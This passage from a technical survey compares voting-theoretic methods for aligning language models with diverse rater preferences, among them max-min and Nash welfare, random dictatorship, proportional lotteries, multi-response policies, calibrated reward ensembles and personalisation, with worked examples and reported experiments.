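Identifying the worst-off group requires comparing utility between groups, and votes give little basis for this. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model leaves all its predictions unchanged. But this shift can stop MaxMin-RLHF from ever treating that group as the worst off. Unless something else fixes the zero point, which group the method protects can depend on an arbitrary offset from training.

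The scale of the scores is also uncertain, because we cannot tell from votes whether raters feel strongly or rate carefully. The next table shows how much this matters in set 2 by changing the minority's utilities for all three colours while keeping everyone's ranking the same.

| Minority's utilities | Blue's share, max-min | Blue's share, Nash | Blue's share, smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
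| As given | 17% | 56% | 75% |
| Multiplied by 3 | 44% | 56% | 50% |
| Increased by 0.1 | 25% | 76% | 75% |

Max-min is the hardest of the three objectives to justify from votes alone because it requires both a meaningful zero for each group and a common unit of utility. Nash welfare requires only the zero, and regret only the common unit. The robust lottery of Khalaf and colleagues avoids comparing utilities across groups by counting votes within each group, but it ignores how strongly people feel.

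### Group boundaries and misreporting

The developer's choice of groups can matter as much as the objective. Suppose 51% of raters prefer a, the rest prefer b, and each gets a utility of 1 from the preferred response and 0 from the other. If the groups are those who prefer a and those who prefer b, max-min gives each response half the time. If the groups are men and women, and 51% of each group prefer a, max-min always gives a, as the robust lottery does.

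Finding groups from the votes removes some of this discretion, though MaxMin-RLHF still requires the developer to choose how many there are. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) avoids that choice too. Its method starts with many candidate policies and puts the votes in random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first vote, then those that also agree with the second, and so on, skipping any vote that no remaining candidate agrees with. Repeating this with new orders, and making small random changes to the survivors, produces a varied set of policies.

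Different vote orders favour different people, so even a small group's votes sometimes come first. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if votes contain no errors, each hidden group's best policy is Pareto-optimal for the votes, which is the kind of policy the search is designed to find. With real raters, a careless vote can also come first and eliminate good candidates. The developer must still combine the resulting policies or choose between them.

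Groups could also misreport how much they value each colour. In set 2, if the minority claims that every colour is worth only a third of its true value, max-min always gives red. The minority's true utility rises from 0.25 to 0.30, while the majority's falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Under Nash welfare the same lie has no effect, but the majority can gain by claiming that red is worth nothing, which raises blue's share from 56% to 60%. Under a maximal lottery, neither group could gain by lying here, because blue is a Condorcet winner.

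Raters who only compare responses cannot state their utilities directly, but they can make their regret look larger by voting more consistently than their feelings warrant. Paid raters may have little reason to do this and may not know how developers will use their votes. Organised users of a public chatbot could have both the motive and the knowledge, so a rule that gives more weight to strong feelings is safer with recruited raters than with open feedback.

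## Giving groups probability in proportion to their size

Max-min and Nash welfare depend on how much each group has at stake, which is hard to infer from votes and which organised raters can exaggerate. A proportional rule needs only the size of each group. If 40% of raters put a response first, the model should give that response about 40% of the time.

### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship gives groups probability in exact proportion to their size by drawing a rater at random and returning that rater's first choice. In the five-rater example, it returns blue 60% of the time and red 40%. When the majority cycles among a₁, a₂ and a₃, the 40% bloc's response is returned 40% of the time, whereas under NLHF it is never returned.

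Raters also have no reason to lie. A rater's ranking matters only if the rule draws that rater, and naming anything but a true favourite would then bring a worse response. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every rule with this property is a random mixture of rules in which either only one rater can affect the outcome or only two fixed responses can win. One such mixture draws two responses at random and holds a majority vote between them, but it can return a response that everyone ranks below a third one. When there are at least three responses, the only rules that give raters no reason to lie and never make this mistake are random mixtures of dictatorships. Random dictatorship is the mixture that treats all raters equally.

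Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that Gibbard's result also excludes every rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner. With only two responses, however, a simple majority vote chooses the Condorcet winner and gives nobody a reason to lie, so the theorem is no argument for splitting the probability in a 51–49 vote.

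It also assumes that raters are never indifferent. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that when raters may be indifferent between options, no version of random dictatorship is both efficient and able to prevent raters from gaining by lying. Ties are normal when people rate chatbot answers, since a rater may like many wordings of an answer equally.

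More seriously, random dictatorship ignores everything below a rater's first choice. Suppose half the raters like L best and half like R best, and each rater gets a utility of 1 from their favourite, 0 from the opposing answer and 0.9 from a compromise, C. Random dictatorship never chooses C, so each rater's expected utility is 0.5, although always choosing C would give everyone 0.9.

The loss can grow with the number of responses. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and 0 to everyone else, and another response is worth 0.9 to everyone. If raters rank accurately, random dictatorship achieves an average utility of 0.01. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that random dictatorship's distortion grows in proportion to the number of responses even when raters choose less consistently between similar responses.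 The maximal lottery's distortion does not grow with the number of responses, and stays at 2.53 when the comparison sharpness is β = 5.

### What pairwise votes reveal about first choices

Random dictatorship would answer C 20% of the time in Population 1 and 60% of the time in Population 2, yet the two populations have identical preference probabilities. As Kim and colleagues conclude from a similar pair, no method that uses only those probabilities can implement it. (A small ensemble of reward models cannot always stand in for the population either, since *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) proves that a few rankings cannot always preserve every vote share.)

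The obstacle disappears when the model only chooses between two options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, assuming that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features. It considers a model that picks each option with its fitted Bradley–Terry probability instead of always taking the higher-scoring one. If training and use involve the same mix of questions, each rater gets the same average utility from this model as they would if a randomly drawn rater made the choice on each question. If raters also choose reliably and the mix of raters is the same for every question, the result is random dictatorship.

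The match holds only on average across questions, so the model can still misrepresent raters on any particular question. It also disappears if training pushes the policy towards the highest score, as RLHF with a weak penalty does.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a small group cares strongly and the majority barely cares. They measure welfare relative to a coin flip between the two options, which makes the loss look larger. Suppose option b is worth 10 to each of 10% of raters and option a is worth 1 to each of the rest. Always answering b gives an average welfare of 1, a coin flip gives 0.95 and random dictatorship gives 0.91. By their measure, random dictatorship does worse than the baseline, although it achieves 91% of the best average.

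They found no such pattern in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. Random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best welfare in these data, and when choices were highly consistent, it spread welfare more evenly between people than the other methods did. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses would have been better off with a coin flip.

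### A limit on each group's size

Kim and colleagues look for the best substitute that pairwise votes allow. Write w(y) for the share of raters who rank y first. Their proportionality axiom requires that, for every response y,

π(y) ≥ α · w(y),

where α is above zero and may depend on the population. If α is 1, every group gets exactly its share.

No rule can satisfy this axiom and also give a Condorcet winner all the probability. With a 51–49 split, the majority's response is the Condorcet winner and must get probability 1. The other response then gets 0, which is less than α · 0.49 for any positive α.

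The proof needs only two responses because the axiom rules out giving any group's favourite zero probability. The axiom is otherwise weak, since α can be tiny. NLHF with a penalty satisfies it whenever the reference model gives every response some probability. With an even reference model and a 51–49 vote, α is 0.55 at τ = 0.01 and about 0.0001 at τ = 0.001. A useful guarantee therefore has to specify a value for α.

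To get one, Kim and colleagues use the votes to limit how large each group can be. Everyone who ranks y first votes for it in every contest. The group can therefore be no larger than y's lowest vote share,

u(y) = min over z of P(y ≻ z), where z is any other response.

Their rule gives each response a probability proportional to this limit:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z), summed over all responses z.

Since w(y) is at most u(y), the rule satisfies the axiom with α = 1/Σ u(z), and a developer can calculate this α from the votes alone.

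In the five-rater example, blue gets 60% of the vote in both of its contests, so its limit is 60%. Red gets 40% against blue and 100% against green, so its limit is 40%. Green's limit is zero because it loses unanimously to red. The limits add up to 100%, and the policy answers blue 60% of the time and red 40%, as random dictatorship does. For the 40% bloc, the limit is 40% for each of the four responses. These limits add up to 160%, so each response gets 25%.

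| Population | Maximal lottery | Random dictatorship | Policy proportional to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Blue 100% | Blue 60%, red 40% | Blue 60%, red 40% |
| 45% rank red, blue, green; 35% blue, green, red; 20% green, red, blue | Red 60%, blue 10%, green 30% | Red 45%, blue 35%, green 20% | Red 45%, blue 35%, green 20% |
| 40% put b first; 60% put b last and split over a₁, a₂ and a₃ | a₁, a₂ and a₃, a third each | b 40%; a₁, a₂ and a₃ 20% each | 25% each |
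| Population 1 | C 100% | L 40%, C 20%, R 40% | L 29%, C 43%, R 29% |
| Population 2 | C 100% | L 20%, C 60%, R 20% | L 29%, C 43%, R 29% |
| 51 rank L, C, R; 49 rank R, C, L | L 100% | L 51%, R 49% | L 34%, C 33%, R 33% |

In the last row, the rule gives C a third of the probability although nobody ranks it first. The pairwise votes would be the same if 49 raters ranked C, R, L, another 49 ranked L, R, C and two ranked L, C, R, so the rule has to give C some probability in case some raters do rank it first. Here the mistake gives some probability to everyone's second choice, which random dictatorship would never choose.

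The guarantee weakens as more responses remain in contention. For any two responses, u(y) + u(z) is at most P(y ≻ z) + P(z ≻ y), which is 1. The limits for n responses therefore add up to at most n/2, so α is at least 2/n. No method that uses only pairwise votes can guarantee a higher α for every population, because if every pair ties, some response gets at most 1/n of the probability, and half of the raters might rank that response first. With 20 responses and 1,000 simulated raters whose tastes varied considerably, the guaranteed α averaged 0.34, above the worst case of 0.1.

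### Wordings and organised voting

A language model can word one answer in many ways, and the rule counts each wording separately. Suppose 51% of raters prefer any wording of answer a to answer b, 49% prefer b, and both groups split evenly between any two wordings of a. If a has one wording, b gets 49% of the probability. If a has ten, each wording has a limit of 50% and b's limit is still 49%, so b gets only 9%. The preference matching that Xiao and colleagues proposed has the same weakness, but random dictatorship would keep b at 49%.

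The problem goes away if raters agree on the best wording, since the other wordings then lose to it unanimously and get zero probability. Otherwise a developer would have to apply the rule to positions instead of texts, which means deciding which texts express the same position.

The proportional rule resists organised lying better than a maximal lottery does. When there is a strict Condorcet winner, no single rater can gain by misreporting to a maximal lottery, but a group can. Suppose 10 of 24 raters put response d first, six put e first and eight put f first, and each group splits evenly on the other two. Then d beats e by 14 to 10 and f by 13 to 11, and the maximal lottery always gives d. If the four raters who rank f, d, e claim to rank f, e, d, then e beats d by 14 to 10, which creates a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives f half of the time. Under the proportional rule, the same lie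 raises f from 32% to only 34%.

Kim and colleagues prove that a group with share w of the raters can never, by misreporting, push its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, which is two thirds for a group with a third of the raters. They build on an example like this one to show that the maximal lottery has no comparable limit, because a group with a third of the raters can gain almost all the probability as the honest margins shrink.

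### Tests on films and language models

Developers may want something between a proportional policy and majority rule. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter, written here as κ:

π(y) ∝ u(y) · exp(κ · u(y)).

At κ = 0 this is the proportional rule. As κ grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest limit. If there is a Condorcet winner, it has the highest limit, because no other response wins more than half of the vote in every contest. For a 51–49 split, the majority's response gets 56% of the probability at κ = 10, 88% at κ = 100 and 99% at about κ = 230.

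The first test used rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people in the MovieLens dataset. The researchers drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons from these rankings and repeated the experiment 50 times. They measured how often people would prefer each policy's film to one drawn uniformly at random. They also measured how proportional each policy was, using the lowest ratio of π(y) to w(y).

| Policy | Win rate against a random film | Proportionality, α |
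|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| NLHF | 0.771 | 0 |
| Proportional rule, κ = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Proportional rule, largest κ | 0.778 | 0 |

At κ = 0, even the worst-represented group got nearly half of its share. But the proportional rule kept only about a third of RLHF's advantage over a random film, which has a win rate of 0.5. This measure favours RLHF because the win rate against a random film is the Borda score, which RLHF is designed to maximise.

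A second set of tests trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. In one, 1,000 simulated raters ranked ten colours. The other two used about 52,000 prompts from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset and two artificial groups that made up 80% and 20% of the raters. The groups disagreed about whether answers should suit a schoolchild or a PhD student in the expertise test, and whether they should be friendly or unfriendly in the style test. The tests used DPO for comparison because the fixed dataset did not suit NLHF. Each cell gives the win rate against the original model, then α.

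| Test | κ = 0 | κ = 0.0001 | κ = 0.01 | κ = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.616, 0.088 | 0.688, 0.024 | 0.696, 0.018 | 0.843, 0.0003 | 0.857, 0.000 |
| Expertise | 0.761, 0.143 | 0.761, 0.142 | 0.763, 0.139 | 0.764, 0.127 | 0.770, 0.132 |
| Style | 0.840, 0.501 | 0.843, 0.420 | 0.843, 0.364 | 0.853, 0.364 | 0.848, 0.379 |

Most of the fall in α in the colour test must come from how training went, so the results do not confirm Kim and colleagues' claim that κ controls the trade-off. Raising κ from 0 to 1 can reduce a response's target probability by at most a factor of e, about 2.7, because u is never above 1, but α fell by a factor of almost 300. Between κ = 0 and κ = 0.0001 the target hardly changes, yet α fell by nearly three quarters.

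On Alpaca-GPT4 the trade-off almost disappears. DPO, which does not aim for proportionality, had a higher α than the proportional method at κ = 1 in both tests. The researchers blame noise from GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that classified the answers. But with two groups the rule should return exactly 80–20, for an α of 1, and the best results were 0.14 for expertise and 0.50 for style. If the smaller group got less than its share, as the high win rates suggest, it got its kind of answer about 3% of the time for expertise and 10% for style. The rule works in a table of 20 films, but these experiments do not show that training can make a language model follow it.

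### A Markov chain that matches 51–49

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose a method that also returns 51–49 in the simplest case. It starts with a response x from the reference model and replaces it with a response y, drawn with probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) measures how strongly raters prefer y to x. Repeating this step many times brings the distribution of responses close to a fixed one, which is the target policy.

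One choice of U is the log-odds of the vote, log(P(y ≻ x)/P(x ≻ y)). Suppose 51% of raters prefer a to b and the reference model produces both equally often. If the current response is a, the weights for staying and for moving to b are 1 and 49/51, so the next response is a with probability 0.51. If the current response is b, the weights for moving to a and for staying are 51/49 and 1, so the probability of a is again 0.51. The chain therefore produces response a 51% of the time and response b 49% of the time.

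If U is P(y ≻ x) − 1/2, the weights are much closer together and the result is 50.25% to 49.75%. With this U, b would get 38% of the probability even if every rater preferred a. Koriyama and Liang's results imply that the chain, RLHF and NLHF all have the same target for any U with U(x, y) = −U(y, x) when there are only two responses.

The log-odds version matches the split among raters only because the reference model is even and there are two responses. An uneven reference model distorts the result just as it does for RLHF with τ = 1. In the population with the 40% bloc, the method gives b 17.5% when the reference model is even. The method is not a proportional rule because it doesn't use an estimate of how many raters put each response first. Koriyama and Liang leave its voting properties and its use on real language models to future work.

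A chain that always moves to the response the majority prefers to the current one may help users who reject the first answer. In the three-colour cycle with equal groups, users need two attempts on average to get their favourite colour from such a chain, compared with three if they keep drawing from the NLHF policy. But in a 51–49 vote, the chain never leaves response a once it gets there, so the minority could ask forever without getting response b.

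### The price of a proportional lottery

Suppose 60% of users prefer a, 40% prefer b, and the model cannot tell them apart. Always answering a gives a random user the preferred answer 60% of the time. A proportional lottery does so with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The eight-point loss is the net effect of two larger changes. Each majority member gets their preferred answer 60% of the time instead of always, and each minority member gets theirs 40% of the time instead of never.

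If the majority's share is s, the loss is (1 − s)(2s − 1). The loss is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when the split is 75–25, and it is near zero in close votes, where majority rule looks most arbitrary.

Average welfare under a lottery lies between the averages for the two answers, so the lottery is never better than both, however strongly people feel. If members of the minority care more than 1.5 times as much as members of the majority, the lottery beats always answering a, but always answering b beats both. The case for proportionality therefore has to rest on fairness or on uncertainty about who cares more.

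### Is a chance enough?

Fairness matters most for a persistent minority. Over many prompts, a 40% group that loses every vote under majority rule would get its preferred answer about 40% of the time under a proportional lottery. Brandl and colleagues add that the probabilities can represent shares of time.

But a person who asks one important question gets a single answer, not an average. In the 60–40 case, 60% of the minority still get the answer they reject, and 40% of the majority now get one they reject too. The lottery cannot direct b to the people who want it, so most of the users who receive b belong to the majority.

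That result is poor for a minority that wants answers to suit its own members, but much better for one that wants other people to encounter its view, since a model that always answers a would hide b from everyone. A compromise may serve both sides better than either outcome. In the example where L's and R's supporters each value C at 0.9, a minority that insisted on its share of the answers would leave its own members worse off than C would.

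A group's share need not depend on luck either. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) considers rules that choose responses for a whole series of prompts and give each group influence in proportion to its size. Over ten prompts, a 40% group that always votes together could claim four of the responses. A separate lottery on each prompt would give it four on average, but no more than one about 5% of the time. Using a rule for the whole series requires knowing which raters agree across prompts and deciding how far down a rater's ranking a response still counts as acceptable.

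None of this applies to questions of fact, where a proportional policy repeats raters' mistakes, as preference matching does. If 5% of raters believe a wrong dose of a medicine is correct, random dictatorship gives that dose in one answer in 20, mostly to people who do not share the belief. Even a tiny group matters when requests are dangerous. If one rater in 1,000 ranks working instructions for a weapon first, a proportional policy provides those instructions 1,000 times in a million requests.

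As with the welfare objectives, a developer has to remove such responses first. This requires someone to decide which questions are matters of opinion, and groups will disagree about that too. A proportional rule cannot settle the disagreement, because giving each side its share would restore some of the excluded responses.

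## Several responses or several models instead of one policy

A proportional lottery often gives people a response they dislike, because all users share one policy and each sees a single response. Majority rule harms minorities for the same reason. If a policy served only one person, its maximal lottery would be that person's first choice, and nobody would be outvoted. Developers can get closer to that situation by showing each user several responses or by letting the policy depend on who is asking.

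### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can represent people with different values.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a list or in one response that combines them. (The Overton window is the range of political ideas that the public accepts at a given time.) An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A maximal lottery draws one response at a time, so it reliably presents the whole range only when an overview beats every one-sided answer in a majority vote. If 51% of raters put the same one-sided answer first, the overview gets no probability. Whether RLHF produces an overview also depends on raters' tastes,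 as Sorensen and colleagues point out. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead makes presenting several perspectives an explicit training goal, even for a single small model. One danger is false balance, where a poorly supported view gets as much space as a well-supported one.

A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a philosophical school or a culture. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a case of this, with the user's values as the perspective. NLHF can produce a steerable model because it treats each prompt as a separate game, including prompts that state a perspective. This works only if raters judge how well each response fits the stated perspective. If they vote for what they would like to read themselves, the majority's taste decides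 the result whatever perspective the prompt states.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. A maximal lottery cannot do this in general, since it turns a 51–49 split into 100–0. Random dictatorship matches the population's distribution if people's answers are their first choices. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributionally pluralistic models mainly for simulating populations, such as to test a survey, and warn that they would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

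### Choosing among k responses

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that shows each user k responses and lets the user pick a favourite. The model wins against a rival that gives one response if the user likes at least one of the k responses as much as the rival's.

In the five-rater example, two responses are enough to satisfy everyone. If the model shows blue and red, three raters pick blue and two pick red, and no rival can offer any of them something better. Two draws from the NLHF policy are both blue, which leaves two raters with their last choice.

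Cai and Zheng prove that, for any population and any k, some policy wins at least k/(k + 1) of comparisons against every rival when the user sees k independent draws from it. No method can guarantee more in general. At k = 1 the guarantee is one half, the same as for NLHF, and it approaches 1 as k grows.

Extra draws from an NLHF policy may add almost nothing. If 51% of raters prefer response a and 49% prefer response b, the policy always produces a, so k draws give k copies of a and win only 51% of comparisons against b. Cai and Zheng use such close votes to prove that repeated sampling from NLHF cannot guarantee a win rate that exceeds one half by any fixed amount, however large k is.

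The guarantee also gives sizeable groups a chance of seeing their first choice. Suppose a share w of users ranks y first, and the k draws leave y out with probability m. A rival that always gives y then wins at least w · m of comparisons. The guarantee limits this to 1/(k + 1), so m is at most 1/((k + 1)w).

| Responses shown, k | Guaranteed win rate | Win rate of k NLHF draws against b, 51–49 vote | Least chance that a 40% group sees its first choice |
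|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 51% | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | 51% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 51% | 75% |
| 99 | 99% | 51% | 97.5% |

A group of 1% has no such protection until k reaches 100.

To find a suitable policy, Cai and Zheng propose a game with k + 1 players. Each player gives one response and scores the share of raters who prefer it to all k of the others. The proof is short:

1. The game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy.
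2. At most one player can win each rater, so by symmetry each player scores at most 1/(k + 1).
3. No player can gain by switching, so no response beats k draws from the policy more than 1/(k + 1) of the time.
4. The k draws therefore do at least as well as any rival in k/(k + 1) of comparisons.

A response here has to beat all the opponents at once, unlike in Wu and colleagues' multiplayer game, so copying a popular response is a poor strategy.

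With k = 2 in the five-rater example, the equilibrium policy gives blue 55% of the time and red 45%. Because the draws are independent, users see both colours only about half the time. A model that chose the two responses together could always show both. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because standard training produces models that give one response at a time, and because the number of possible sets of responses grows exponentially with k.

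A policy designed for many draws can be a poor choice for users who see only one. With a single draw, the policy for k = 9 guarantees a win rate of 10%, while NLHF guarantees 50%. Cai and Zheng prove that a self-play method converges to a suitable policy in the limit, but they have not tested it on language models.

Someone also has to choose among the responses. Few users want to read nine answers, so a provider might have a second model choose for them. If that model has no information about the user, its best guess in a 51–49 vote is a, the majority's choice, so the minority again gets the response it likes less.

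### Reward models that disagree as raters do

A developer can instead train several policies, each with its own reward model. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines a weighted set of reward models as pairwise calibrated if, on every pair of responses, the models' weights split in the same proportions as the raters. In the five-rater example, a reward model with a weight of 60% could rank blue first, red second and green third, and another with a weight of 40% could rank red first, green second and blue third. Together they reproduce all three votes exactly.

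The method needs several votes on each pair, but not the raters' identities or groups. After training a policy on each reward model, the developer can show users all the policies' responses, let them choose a policy, or draw one at random according to the weights. In the five-rater example, the random draw gives the same result as random dictatorship.

An ensemble is ε-calibrated if the squared difference between its split and the raters' split is at most ε on average. The main theorem is that an ensemble of size proportional to 1/ε is enough, however many raters and responses there are. This can be seen by drawing a random panel of k raters and giving each one a reward model that matches their preferences. If a share p of the population prefers one response to another, the panel's share has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, the average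 squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to an error of about ten percentage points on a typical pair.

Developers cannot observe each rater's full preferences, so they must build the ensemble from vote shares. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. Their practical method adds one reward model at a time, training each new model on the error that the existing ones leave and then adjusting all the weights.

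The researchers tested it on four datasets, ranging from 3,217 to 263,256 pairs. Human raters supplied the votes in three, and scores from other models were used instead in the largest. They trained eight reward models per dataset, starting from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than any single reward model could achieve by always siding with the majority. The improvement levelled off at about six models.

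That baseline is easy to beat when votes are close, because a model that always predicts 0% or 100% has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60–40 pair. A single Bradley–Terry model can also predict 60% for one pair, but a policy that maximises its score would still always give one response. The researchers also checked that the reward models ranked texts differently, but they did not train a policy for each.

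An ensemble can have a low average error and still leave out a small group. Leaving out 10% of the raters adds at most 0.1² = 0.01 to the error of an otherwise perfect ensemble. Halpern and colleagues use this tolerance to remove outliers, which are reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, and prove that the rest can stay nearly calibrated. This can remove extreme views, but the test only measures disagreement. Suppose a perfectly calibrated ensemble includes an 8% bloc that disagrees with the other 92% on every pair. Under a setting of the theorem that keeps the error within 0.01, the developer could remove the bloc whether or not its views were harmful.

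The ensemble may also contain views that nobody holds, because different sets of rankings can produce the same pairwise votes. When 51 raters rank L, C, R and 49 rank R, C, L, a perfectly calibrated ensemble could give 49% of its weight to a reward model that ranks L, R, C. A user who picked that model's policy would get a ranking that no rater has, with the opposing answer R above the compromise C. Halpern and colleagues suggest asking raters to rank or choose from larger sets.

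Different policies can also represent different objectives. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a small portfolio of policies that includes a near-optimal policy for each of a wide range of ways to combine people's interests. Decision-makers can then compare actual policies before they commit to a definition of welfare.

### Lotteries that depend on the user

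Heymann (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Aggregation*, computes a separate maximal lottery for each kind of user. The system represents each user by an embedding, a list of numbers that may summarise past interactions, stated preferences or demographic data. It cannot distinguish users with the same embedding, so they share a lottery.

The algorithm builds on an urn process from Brandl and Brandt's *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021). Each ball in the urn is labeled with a response. A random voter draws two balls, picks the response they prefer, and relabels the other ball with it. Both balls go back, and occasionally a random ball is relabeled at random. Over many rounds, the frequency with which each response wins comes close to a maximal lottery. Heymann replaces the urn with a small neural network that takes a user's embedding and predicts how many balls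 each response should have. When preferences form a cycle, the contents of the urn keep oscillating, so a second network learns their average.

In the experiments, users and responses were points on a plane, each user preferred the nearer of two responses, and the system knew only which square of a grid the user was in. The trained network won 50% of comparisons against the exact maximal lottery for each square, which is the best possible result. It won 62% to 78% against Borda winners. Heymann computed Borda winners for the whole population and for each square but does not specify which these figures use, so personalisation may account for some of the advantage. The experiments did not involve a language model.

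*Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems* (Heymann, 2025), a shorter version, uses two groups that the system can tell apart. In one group, as in the five-rater example, a reward model would reject the response that the majority prefers. The network learned the maximal lottery for each group, so the majority in the group with this conflict got the response it preferred.

In *EGGROLL-IPO*, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues object that companies align models to rules the companies write themselves. They want users to have more say over a single shared model. Their method uses evolution strategies, which try many random changes to a model's parameters and move the model towards the changes that score well. Each machine has to send back only a score, whereas ordinary training exchanges large amounts of data between machines. People could therefore contribute their own computing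 power and preferences. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced the underlying algorithm, EGGROLL, which makes evolution strategies efficient for models with billions of parameters.

The choice of score determines the voting rule. If a response scores +1 for winning a comparison and −1 for losing, training follows the Borda count. Lamerton and colleagues instead aim for the maximal lottery, using a loss called online identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO did better than the simple score in three controlled experiments, one of which had cyclic preferences. But users still share one policy, so a 51–49 vote gives the majority's response all the probability.

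### Outvoted within a subgroup

Suppose a model serves two equally large groups, and 60% of all users prefer a to b.

| | Prefer a | Prefer b | Shared policy gives | Group's own policy gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 90% | 10% | a | a |
| **Group 2** | 30% | 70% | a | b |

Separate policies raise the share of users who get their preferred response from 60% to 80%. With two responses, splitting the users can never lower this share, because giving each group its majority's choice satisfies at least as many of its members as the shared policy did. But the 30% of group 2 who prefer response a no longer get it, because they were part of the overall majority but are a minority within their group.

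If both groups split 51–49 in favour of a, giving each group its own policy changes nothing. Conditioning on the user removes the majority problem only if people with the same embedding agree. Otherwise, the problem recurs within the subgroup. Demographic traits are unlikely to be enough, since Ali and colleagues found substantial disagreement within the groups they studied. Halpern and colleagues also cite evidence that raters who match on every recorded trait can disagree sharply.

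Dividing raters into more groups might increase agreement within each group, but each group would supply fewer votes. If 2,500 votes come equally from 25 groups, each supplies 100, and a group that prefers a to b by 55 to 45 will appear to prefer b about one time in six.

### Narrower views, private traits and shared decisions

Perfect personalisation would give everyone their first choice, but on a political question it could mean that nobody saw the other side's answer. A minority that wanted to persuade others would lose the audience that a proportional lottery offers. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly to avoid creating echo chambers. Showing every user both L and R would keep both views visible but would make the answer longer.

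Personalisation also requires a model to know or guess things about the user, such as their politics when choosing between L and R. Other questions might require their religion or health. Users may not want a company to hold such guesses, even correct ones. Guesses based on group membership can also be wrong, as they are for the 30% of group 2 who prefer a. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad categories can stereotype the people in them. Letting users state their own perspective avoids guessing, but users who state nothing still need a default, which is a shared policy.

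A developer has to make some decisions that apply to everyone, such as which perspectives a model may adopt and which answers count as reasonable. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes that a jury of simulated raters vote on a model's outputs. In a preliminary test with data from PRISM, changing the make-up of the jury or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome, especially when jurors disagreed.

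Refusals are the hardest case, because the people at risk may not be the ones asking. Suppose 51% of raters want a model to refuse a dangerous request and 49% want it to answer. Showing both responses would give the user the dangerous answer, so it would not be a compromise. A policy that refused 51% of the time would offer little more protection, because someone who asked five times would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one answer. The maximal lottery would refuse every time, but only while a majority of raters preferred refusal.
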